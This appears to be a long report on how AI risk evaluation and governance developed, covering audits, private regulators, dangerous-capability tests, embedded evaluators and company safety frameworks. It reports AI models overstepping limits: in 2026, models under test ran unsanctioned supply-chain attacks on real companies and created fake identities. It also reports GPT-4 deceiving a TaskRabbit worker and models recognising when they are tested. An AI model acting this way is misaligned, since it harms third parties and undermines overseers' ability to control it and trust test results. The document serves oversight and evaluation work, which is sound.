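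Their description of responsible development comes close to a safety framework. A responsible company would test a system during development, evaluate its likely effects on society before release, and be willing to delay release or abandon the project. The agreements they hoped for between companies resemble the later voluntary commitments. But they did not say what result should cause a delay, and they admitted that it might be unclear in practice whether a company was keeping an agreement. They also left open how competition would differ if governments led AI development, a question that took up much more of Dafoe's agenda.

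### Standards, private regulators and audits

To trust each other, companies need a shared idea of what being careful involves. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) looked to the international bodies that already write technical standards in fields such as cybersecurity and environmental management to provide one. Cihon was an affiliate of Dafoe's centre, and his proposal combines the centre's interest in international coordination with attention to what happens inside laboratories.

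Experts from many countries agree on a standard, which is nominally voluntary, but governments can require it in law or when they buy products, trade treaties can encourage its spread, and customers may insist on it. Cihon wanted standards for how companies do research as well as for finished products. He thought a lab could publicly commit to such a standard to show rivals something about its practices without revealing its technology, which is also one purpose of a published safety framework.

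Cihon saw two obstacles. Customers have little reason to demand standards for basic research because they never see it, and the leading AI labs most worried about risk were "conspicuously absent" from the committees. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) took up the subject five years later and cited Cihon for the observation that most standards work still dealt with market efficiency and ethical concerns. By then, governments had their own institutes that could help write standards for the most capable models.

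Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, wanted compulsory oversight but doubted that governments could supply the expertise. They pointed out that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the entire budget of the US National Science Foundation was about $6 billion. They proposed that governments set the results they wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator of its choice. The government would check the regulators' results and could take away their licences.

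Clark and Hadfield used delivery drones as an example. Someone can alter an image of a panda so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet an AI system that had labelled it correctly now labels it a gibbon. A private regulator could collect attacks of this kind and require drone companies to pass a test against them before using a new model. It could keep some of the attacks secret, because companies may prepare for a test they know. Clark and Hadfield cited car manufacturers that had built software to recognise an emissions test and change the engine's behaviour to pass it.

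Of the proposals from these years, Clark and Hadfield's comes closest to compulsory external audits. They recognised that if only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, those companies cannot support a competitive market of regulators, and that a regulator dependent on one large customer may not want to upset it. This seems a serious problem for the most advanced models, which few companies can afford to train. Clark and Hadfield also suggested that a safety team at a company like OpenAI might leave to become a private regulator. Former lab employees did later found organisations that test models, though at first no law obliged anyone to hire them. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) revived the proposal, partly on the grounds that it would draw on the knowledge of people who work with the technology every day.

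Brundage then led a much larger project on how outsiders could check what AI companies said about themselves. More than 80 organisations had published principles for AI, but these were usually too vague to test. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposed that developers make claims that evidence could support or refute. The paper gave the example of aeroplane passengers, who rely on laws, institutions and technical checks rather than the manufacturer's publicity.

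"Toward Trustworthy AI Development", a paper with 59 authors, made ten recommendations, from rewards for people who find flaws in AI systems to more computing power for universities. One of the two that became particularly important was third-party auditing, in which an independent body gets secure access to private information and checks whether a company's claims are true. The paper described four possible arrangements: an independent auditor with government-backed powers to impose sanctions, audits by several agencies within a government, private expert organisations, and internal audits whose results the company publishes at least in part. It recommended only a task force to study how to carry out audits and pay for them.

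They also recommended red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and look for ways to misuse or break a system. The practice was common in computer security, and some AI companies already had such teams, but few had expert staff or agreed methods for it. OpenAI later used outside red-teamers before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Brundage and his co-authors therefore described much of what became dangerous-capability evaluation, but they were equally concerned with privacy and bias and did not connect a bad result to a decision about release.

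*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report on large general-purpose models, did make this connection. It recommended outside audits during a staged release, and suggested that a neutral board or federal auditors decide who got early access. OpenAI had chosen its own partners for GPT-2, and auditors who depend on the company for access may be afraid to publish unflattering results.

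### Governments as measurers

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it also asked governments to measure progress in AI capabilities more systematically. Jack Clark, who had helped write the announcement, developed this idea after moving to Anthropic. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argued that governments were repeatedly surprised by AI because they lacked the kind of basic information about it that they routinely collect on inflation or road traffic.

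They proposed that governments build permanent teams to test AI systems, follow research and watch for early signs of danger. They modelled this on the work of the American standards agency NIST, which had examined more than a hundred facial recognition systems in 2019 and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. They wanted similar measurements for other systems, repeated continually because companies keep updating their products. Governments could also follow public research in areas such as AI that attacks software, and spend more on defence if attackers seemed to be getting ahead.

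This is recognisably an early design for an AI safety institute, but a footnote shows that Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to analyse what was commercially available, with no more access to a company's information than an ordinary customer would have. Such a team could discover a dangerous ability only after the public had it too, whereas the later institutes tested some models before release. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes much further and argues that companies should have to report their models' capabilities to governments, because otherwise a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

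Whittlestone and Clark also warned in 2021 that companies might end up writing the tests for AI systems if governments did nothing. They predicted that companies would know more and more that officials did not, that lawmakers would react hurriedly to unpleasant surprises, and that the private sector would fund its own systems of measurement, which would serve commercial interests.

### Dafoe in 2020 and 2022

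Dafoe was close to much of this work. OpenAI thanked him for comments on a draft of the GPT-2 announcement, and Cihon also thanked him. He co-wrote *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, though its co-authors did not necessarily agree with all of it.

Dafoe's own writing changed in a different direction. In a September 2020 essay, *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, he argued that much of the value of research in the field comes from training experts, building relationships and improving people's understanding, and not only from specific proposals that somebody adopts. Good advice is then available when somebody has to make an important decision. On this view, the field did not need to know in 2020 whether that decision would fall to a company or a government.

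He also wanted readers who worried about the long term to think beyond a single superintelligent system. AI might instead arrive as many interacting systems, or spread through the economy as electricity did, and it could do great harm by changing the conditions under which people and states compete. These scenarios gave him less reason to focus on a lab's decision about whether to release a particular model.

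By 2022 Dafoe worked at DeepMind, one of the companies whose safety rules and model tests would soon matter a great deal. In *AI Governance: Overview and Theoretical Lenses*, his chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, he considered AI as a general-purpose technology, an information technology and a technology of intelligence. The main dangers he discussed still included war between great powers, along with inequality, authoritarianism and the problem of controlling advanced AI. Company rules and tests were not the chapter's subject.

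## How tests for dangerous capabilities became a basis for policy

In 2019 OpenAI asked its research partners what people might do with GPT-2. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, it let an outside team, ARC Evals, investigate whether the model might gain resources and spread to other computers on its own. ARC Evals was part of the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit, and also tested Claude, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. METR, as ARC Evals is now called, dates its account of these tests to 17 March 2023, three days after GPT-4 came out. By the end of May, researchers from the leading labs, including Dafoe, had proposed that companies use such tests to decide whether to train or release a model.

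### The tests of GPT-4

A language model by itself only writes text, so ARC Evals built a program to act on what the model wrote. The program gave the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of the actions it could take. The model picked one, the program carried it out and returned the result, and the model picked again. A person watched and could intervene.

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) described the method in full in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They tested for "autonomous replication and adaptation", a system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. They tried four agents, built on versions of GPT-4 and Claude, on 12 tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest ones.

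The best-known episode involved TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. GPT-4 wrote messages asking a worker there to solve a puzzle that websites use to block bots. The worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, and the model replied that it had poor eyesight.

ARC Evals found that GPT-4 could not replicate itself, but the evaluators had worked with early versions and could not train the model further for the tasks. Kinniment and her co-authors thought it highly unlikely that casual users could get these models close to the danger level. They also found that results depended heavily on the prompts and the surrounding program, and that the further training labs ordinarily do could improve results considerably. They did not think the same tests would be enough to show that the next generation of models was safe. OpenAI had not said beforehand what result would stop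 GPT-4's release, and it had not done so for GPT-2 either.

### From a test to a decision

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) connected tests to decisions, which earlier work had not done. Many of its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and GovAI. They included Avin, Whittlestone, Clark and Leung, with Dafoe listed last. The paper combined testing, capability indicators and outside oversight in one procedure, whereas Dafoe's 2018 agenda had treated them separately. It describes the later mechanism well, but ARC Evals had already tested two models by then, so the paper deserves only modest credit for foresight.

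Shevlane and his co-authors distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations from alignment evaluations, which measure whether a model is inclined to cause harm. They were concerned with extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. As a rule of thumb, they proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that a malicious user had access to it or that the model itself misbehaved. They listed nine abilities to look for, including cyberattacks, deception, help with weapons and the self-copying that ARC Evals had studied.

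Shevlane and his co-authors proposed that developers start testing before a large training run, on smaller models that might give early warning, and continue at intervals during the run. If a result was worrying enough, the developer should delay or pause the run. Before release, the results would help the developer decide whether the model was safe to offer and with what restrictions. In a footnote, they advised developers not to promise customers or investors a release date, because such a promise would make it harder to act on a bad result.

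They also thought a company might have to test a model before its own engineers used it, since a capable coding assistant could insert hidden flaws into the company's software. At first, companies and governments paid much less attention to such testing than to testing before public release.

The paper recommended that governments require outside audits and write such tests into regulation. It did not specify the score at which a developer would have to stop. Companies set these thresholds, with varying precision, in their own safety frameworks.

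### How an evaluation works

Testers begin with a specific way a model could cause harm, because "dangerous at hacking" is too vague to test. Suppose they are worried that a criminal with modest skills will tell a model to steal research files from a company's network and leave it to work. From this scenario, they can work out that the model must find a way in without help, move from one machine to another and recover from mistakes.

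Testers then choose tasks that represent the route. Early testers mostly borrowed puzzles from hacking competitions, in which a contestant finds a hidden string of text by exploiting a single flaw. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that Britain's AI Security Institute moved away from these puzzles because they were less complex than real networks and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders do. The institute began to build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems and defensive software.

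The third step is elicitation. Besides giving the model good prompts and tools, testers often switch off its safeguards, because a refusal reveals little about ability. The consultancy Booz Allen built an index of how well models carry out cyber operations and scored it on what they did in a live environment, not on what they claimed to have done. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes how one model declined a task on the grounds that it had no credentials, while a version of the same model tuned for security work carried it out. (Booz Allen sells cyber defence and has a commercial interest in the subject.)

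Testers next need something to compare the score with, such as a human baseline or a threshold in a company's own policy. A human baseline might be how long a skilled professional takes, or how much better novices do with the model than with an internet search. As an example of a policy threshold, OpenAI places a model in its top category for cyber risk, "Critical", if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against a hardened target.

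The final decision depends as much on the burden of proof as on the test score. Before GPT-6 Astra was released, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. Requiring a company to rule out danger is stricter than waiting for proof of it, because weak evidence then counts against release. It also gives the company a reason to pay for thorough tests, since only good evidence can clear the model for release.

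### What 50 failures prove

Suppose that a model attempts a task 50 times and fails every time. Let *p* be its true chance of success in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^50. To find the highest value of *p* that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, testers set the expression equal to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

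The model could therefore still succeed 5.8% of the time. That will not deter a criminal who can easily repeat the attack, because 50 attempts would give a 95% chance of getting in at least once.

More attempts narrow the range, but slowly. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, and 100 failures in 100 attempts with a rate of up to 3%. A company would need 299 failures and no successes to show that the rate was below 1%. That is practical for short automated tasks, but it quickly becomes expensive for tests that take a model many hours or need human volunteers.

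The calculation also assumes that the testers ran the model as well as anyone could. If they used a poor prompt or left out a useful tool, the same handicap would affect all 50 attempts and any further 500. Someone with better tools might raise the success rate from 2% to 30%, and no one could tell this from the original data. Kinniment and her co-authors had found this kind of sensitivity with GPT-4, and no statistical formula can correct for it.

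### A full test suite

In 2024 a Google DeepMind team led by Mary Phuong, one of Shevlane's co-authors, published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, an early example of a complete set of tests. The team tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models in four areas: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (a model's ability to copy itself and gain resources), and self-reasoning (its ability to reason about and change its own situation).

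In the persuasion tests, the models talked to paid volunteers. In one, a model tried to get them to donate some of their payment to charity, and in another it tried to convince them of false answers to factual questions. In the cybersecurity tests, the models attempted hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty. The self-proliferation tasks included installing an open-source language model on a server.

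Most models of that generation failed the long tasks, and scores of zero would not have shown how close they were to succeeding. Phuong and her colleagues therefore divided tasks into milestones. They also estimated, in bits, how much help a model would need from a human expert to finish. If the expert has to pick the right action from eight that the model proposes, that counts as three bits, because 2³ = 8. A model that needs fewer bits than its predecessor is closer to success, even if both still fail.

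The team found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs. Persuasion was the most developed of the four areas. The models solved some of the easier hacking puzzles but not the hardest set, and they rarely completed a self-proliferation task without help.

Test suites of this kind go out of date quickly. RepliBench, a later set of 86 tasks in 20 families, covers self-copying in far more detail, including whether a model can pass identity checks and obtain computing power. The score on TakeoverBench's *RepliBench* page is 68%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and the entry had not been updated for 13 months.

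### The hardest network test so far

Cyber tests advanced faster than most. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the model succeeded in six attempts out of ten, compared with three for the earlier one. With so few attempts, chance would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time even if the two versions were equally good. The later version also succeeded three times out of ten on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before.

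The institute then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, which simulates the computers of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute had left a weak route for models to find in earlier test networks, but not in Zero Energy. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether a model could discover a route by itself.

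On 1 December 2026 the institute published results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Result | Median time to success | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, so its true success rate under these conditions is at least 78%, at 95% confidence. The institute's staff had expected the network to stay difficult for much longer. They also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in their ranges before.

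The conditions favoured the models in several ways. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the testers had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with either model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the other conditions most fully. The network had automated defences but no security staff to monitor it and respond. A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers had intended, so they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold, though without any passwords. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

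Some test conditions made the task harder for the models. They had no internet access, and the smaller network gave them fewer ways in. The institute described the results as a lower bound on the models' abilities, and Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. The setup error is probably the most important reservation, because breaking into a network and moving around inside it are different skills, which the institute plans to test separately. But the error is unlikely to explain the difference between the models, assuming that GPT-5.6 Sol started with the same advantage.

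The result supports OpenAI's decision to place both Astra models in its Critical category, particularly under the second condition, which is carrying out a new attack from start to finish against a hardened target. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and gave a more permissive version only to approved security users.

In September, an outside company, Irregular, had reached a somewhat milder conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. In its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85%. Irregular thought GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it did not see successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

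The two evaluations may have used different standards of "hardened". Still, the comparison shows how a test can become too easy to be useful. The older model did almost as well as the newer one on Irregular's individual challenges, but it failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while the newer model succeeded every time. A company that had relied on the easier tests would have seen little change.

### Can anyone trust the tests?

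Critics often point out that a test can show that a model has an ability much more convincingly than it can show that the ability is missing, and the arithmetic above supports them. Shevlane and his co-authors acknowledged this problem, noting that GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers discovered that asking it to reason step by step greatly improved its answers. Developers can respond by setting the threshold well below the level they fear and by treating doubt as a reason for caution, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. But this margin helps only if it is larger than the improvement that better elicitation might produce, which testers can only estimate.

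The test tasks may also not resemble real harm. Booz Allen tested nine leading models on flaws planted by the testers, and all of them scored near the maximum. On a real, previously unseen flaw in a large piece of working software, all nine scored zero, according to The Next Web. The planted flaws alone would have badly exaggerated the danger. Zero Energy partly answers this objection because it had no planted route, but it still leaves out human defenders. Irregular's figures suggest that this omission may matter a lot. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evading detection, barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although it had improved in other areas.

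The same doubt is stronger in biology. Testers can check whether an attack on a simulated network worked, but they cannot ethically ask a volunteer to make a pathogen. They have to rely on written questions or harmless laboratory tasks, and a model that answers every question correctly may still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. An unrealistic test can therefore overstate or understate the danger.

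A developer normally decides what to test for, how much effort to put into testing and what to publish, and it has a financial interest in a reassuring result. Shevlane and his co-authors thought there was no substitute for a company's own tests, because its staff know the model best and have the deepest access to it. But they also wanted testing by outside researchers and auditors, who could keep some tests secret, as Clark and Hadfield had proposed for private regulators. Government institutes and firms such as Irregular provide a check, but they still depend on a company to give them the model, usually near the end of its development.

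Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

None of these objections is a reason to stop testing. Without the tests of 2026, officials would have had only the companies' word for how quickly cyber abilities were growing. The objections do suggest that policy should give much less weight to a clean result, where testers find no dangerous ability, than to a positive one. A model breaking into a hardened network 12 times out of 12 is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, even with the reservations about Zero Energy. The weight a clean result deserves depends on how many attempts the testers made, how good their tools were and whether they could choose the tasks.

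### When tests reached the outside world

Shevlane and his co-authors warned in 2023 that testing could itself do damage. They wrote that a badly managed test of whether a model could copy itself might end with the model doing so. Their real example was milder. GPT-4 had deceived a TaskRabbit worker.

In 2026, models under test attacked real outside systems. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) refers to incidents at the institute itself, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The testers had asked the models only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, but the models exceeded its limits. At OpenAI, the target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and press reports in August described a Meta model that had hacked another company. Some of the incidents were supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker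 tampers with software that other people will install.

A model could attack companies in this way without any hostile aim, because it pursues the assigned goal and ignores where the exercise ends. The incidents also weaken the assumption behind many early safety rules that the danger begins when a company releases a model, since these models did harm while people were testing whether they were dangerous.

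Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute checked whether it would do the same. This time another AI system simulated the entire environment, including the websites and the people, so that nothing the model did could affect real people. The testers again asked only for a cybersecurity evaluation and disabled the filters that normally block attacks. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the model created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It ran unsanctioned attacks more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

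The September test was an alignment evaluation in Shevlane's sense, because it measured whether a model would carry out an attack that nobody had asked for. Zero Energy measured only whether a model could carry one out when told to. The testers chose scenarios that offered the opportunity to attack, and the filters were off, so the 29.2% does not estimate how often GPT-6 Astra would attack real systems. The comparison with older models is more informative. The institute found that the newer model was more likely to overstep.

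### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, also points out that a company may use a powerful model internally long before releasing it. Much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. An outsider who receives a model shortly before release learns nothing about these procedures.

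Apollo Research proposed embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators. At the end of that month, Apollo welcomed the promises in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, but warned that they might not achieve much if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

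Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. It also said that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess. METR sent six people, who received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

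The terms of METR's work can vary considerably. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older arrangement. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and they did not change their conclusions.

METR's embedded team saw far more. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI might speed up AI research. The team agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider with access only to the finished model would have struggled to raise this disagreement, because the threshold concerned Anthropic's own research.

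But readers could not check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose what kinds of evidence were missing. Dafoe had asked in 2018 whether inspectors could verify a system's properties without learning a company's secrets. In this case, METR learned the secrets and the public had to trust its summary.

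On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that would spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. METR would examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

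Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that they got less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. Each evaluator could access only what OpenAI considered necessary for that evaluator's assessment. Goodfire would write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which looked to Mowshowitz a lot like contract work.

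Apollo did secure some protection for its independence. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

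## Company safety frameworks and how firm they have proved

The outside evaluators who entered Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 measure risk partly against thresholds that the companies wrote. In a safety framework, a company states in advance which test results would make it hold a model back. OpenAI had not done this for GPT-2 or GPT-4. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by the end of 2025. Some companies have since loosened their promises, and Anthropic has dropped its central promise. But in August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on a major new model, partly because the model seemed to have reached a threshold in the company's own rules.

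### If X, then Y, or stop

In a safety framework, a company commits to having safeguard Y in place if a model reaches capability X. If Y is not ready, the company stops training the model or does not release it. Looking back on its policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had wanted a way to deal with dangers that did not exist yet but might appear quickly. Language models did little more than chat in September 2023, but two and a half years later they could browse the web, run code and operate a computer.

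Making a commitment conditional also makes it easier to agree on. An engineer who doubts that AI will ever help anyone build a weapon expects to give up nothing by promising strong safeguards in case it does. The company can also limit the most expensive precautions to models capable enough to need them.

Suppose a company gives novices a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a pathogen. The company promises that if a model doubles the share of novices who succeed, it will not release the model until skilled attackers have spent 1,000 hours trying and failing to get past its filters. An outsider with access to the results could check every part of this promise. Real commitments are usually much vaguer about what counts as dangerous, which safeguards are enough, or when the company will withhold a model.

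### A biological threshold from test to publication

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns weapons that already exist. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

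Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that its staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low. But these tests do not show that the risk is high, so Anthropic supported a long trial involving laboratory work. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Anthropic decided to treat uncertainty as a reason for caution, and in May 2025 it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards.

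The most important of these are classifiers, separate programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic also pays people who find ways around them, restricts exemptions to trusted users, and has strengthened its protections against model theft. Such filters can hinder legitimate research. In a post about the biology safeguards on its Fable 5 model, Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

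Anthropic's specialists assess the remaining risk and draft a Risk Report, and other staff criticise the draft. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. If their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

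Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It removes sensitive passages but must disclose that it has done so, and at least 200 employees see the complete text. Its policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version omits important information, or when the trust asks for one. Anthropic has also tried such reviews voluntarily. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's first Risk Report and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

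However, the safeguard did not always cover the contractors whom outside firms recruit to give Anthropic feedback by talking to its models and rating the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting intended for internal use switched off both the biological filters and the logging on this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access. Many of the firms that hired them had no screening that could have stopped even the less skilled attackers Anthropic worries about.

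Anthropic later used another of its models to search the conversations. Of the 1,197 that the model flagged as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the danger in practice, but concluded that it probably had other gaps it did not know about. It also corrected its first Risk Report, from February 2026, changing its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low.

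This is a serious failure of the framework, because Anthropic wrongly believed for most of a year that it was meeting a requirement. But the public knows about it only because Anthropic published it in a report that its own policy requires.

### The first three frameworks

Anthropic's first policy took effect on 19 September 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, advised on it. Anthropic defined a set of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on those that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly blank until it knew more. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

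All three companies set a threshold for helping non-experts make known biological weapons and also cover AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI sorts dangerous models into two levels, High and Critical. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and runs early-warning tests that a model should trigger before it reaches one.

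Each company keeps the final decision for itself. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects under the board's oversight. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to its own governance bodies. Outsiders may test a model or comment on a report, but none of the three companies gave them a veto.

The companies also reserved the right to loosen their commitments if competitors were less careful. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar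 ones. The second version of Anthropic's framework allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

Each exception makes some sense on its own, because one company's restraint prevents little additional harm if a competitor already sells a model with the same dangerous ability. Together, though, the exceptions mean that one careless developer could lead all the others to loosen their rules.

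### Scoring the promises

Most of the twelve companies published their frameworks after a pledge at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined what these documents commit the companies to do. Their organisation, SaferAI, drew up 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each company on each criterion, quoted the passage that supported each score and suggested an improvement, for a total of 780 judgements.

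Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and her co-authors also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best practice found anywhere among the twelve on every criterion:

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
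| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy arrangements that other industries have used for decades. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic got 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer.

The frameworks are weakest in the parts that a conditional commitment depends on. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would take a step "as appropriate", so an outsider cannot predict what the company will do or show afterwards that it broke a commitment. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks work better for a company's own planning than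 for helping others hold it accountable.

However, they scored documents, not behaviour. A company with a vague framework might be careful in practice, and Anthropic had the best score while its filters were off for 50,000 contractors. The standard, which SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, had helped to write, is also demanding. Someone who thinks AI companies cannot yet measure risk as airlines do will find 34% less alarming. Even if the standard is unfair, comparing the companies shows that many had left out precautions that a competitor had already promised.

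### Nine versions in under three years

A company that can change its safety policy at will is bound by it only as long as it wants to be. Anthropic has changed its policy eight times. It deserves some credit for publishing a dated list of every version, with reasons for most changes, because this makes its record easier to criticise than those of companies that revise their policies quietly.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
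|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Tests no longer fixed in advance; ability to self-copy no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
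| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; Anthropic states that it may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trust may demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
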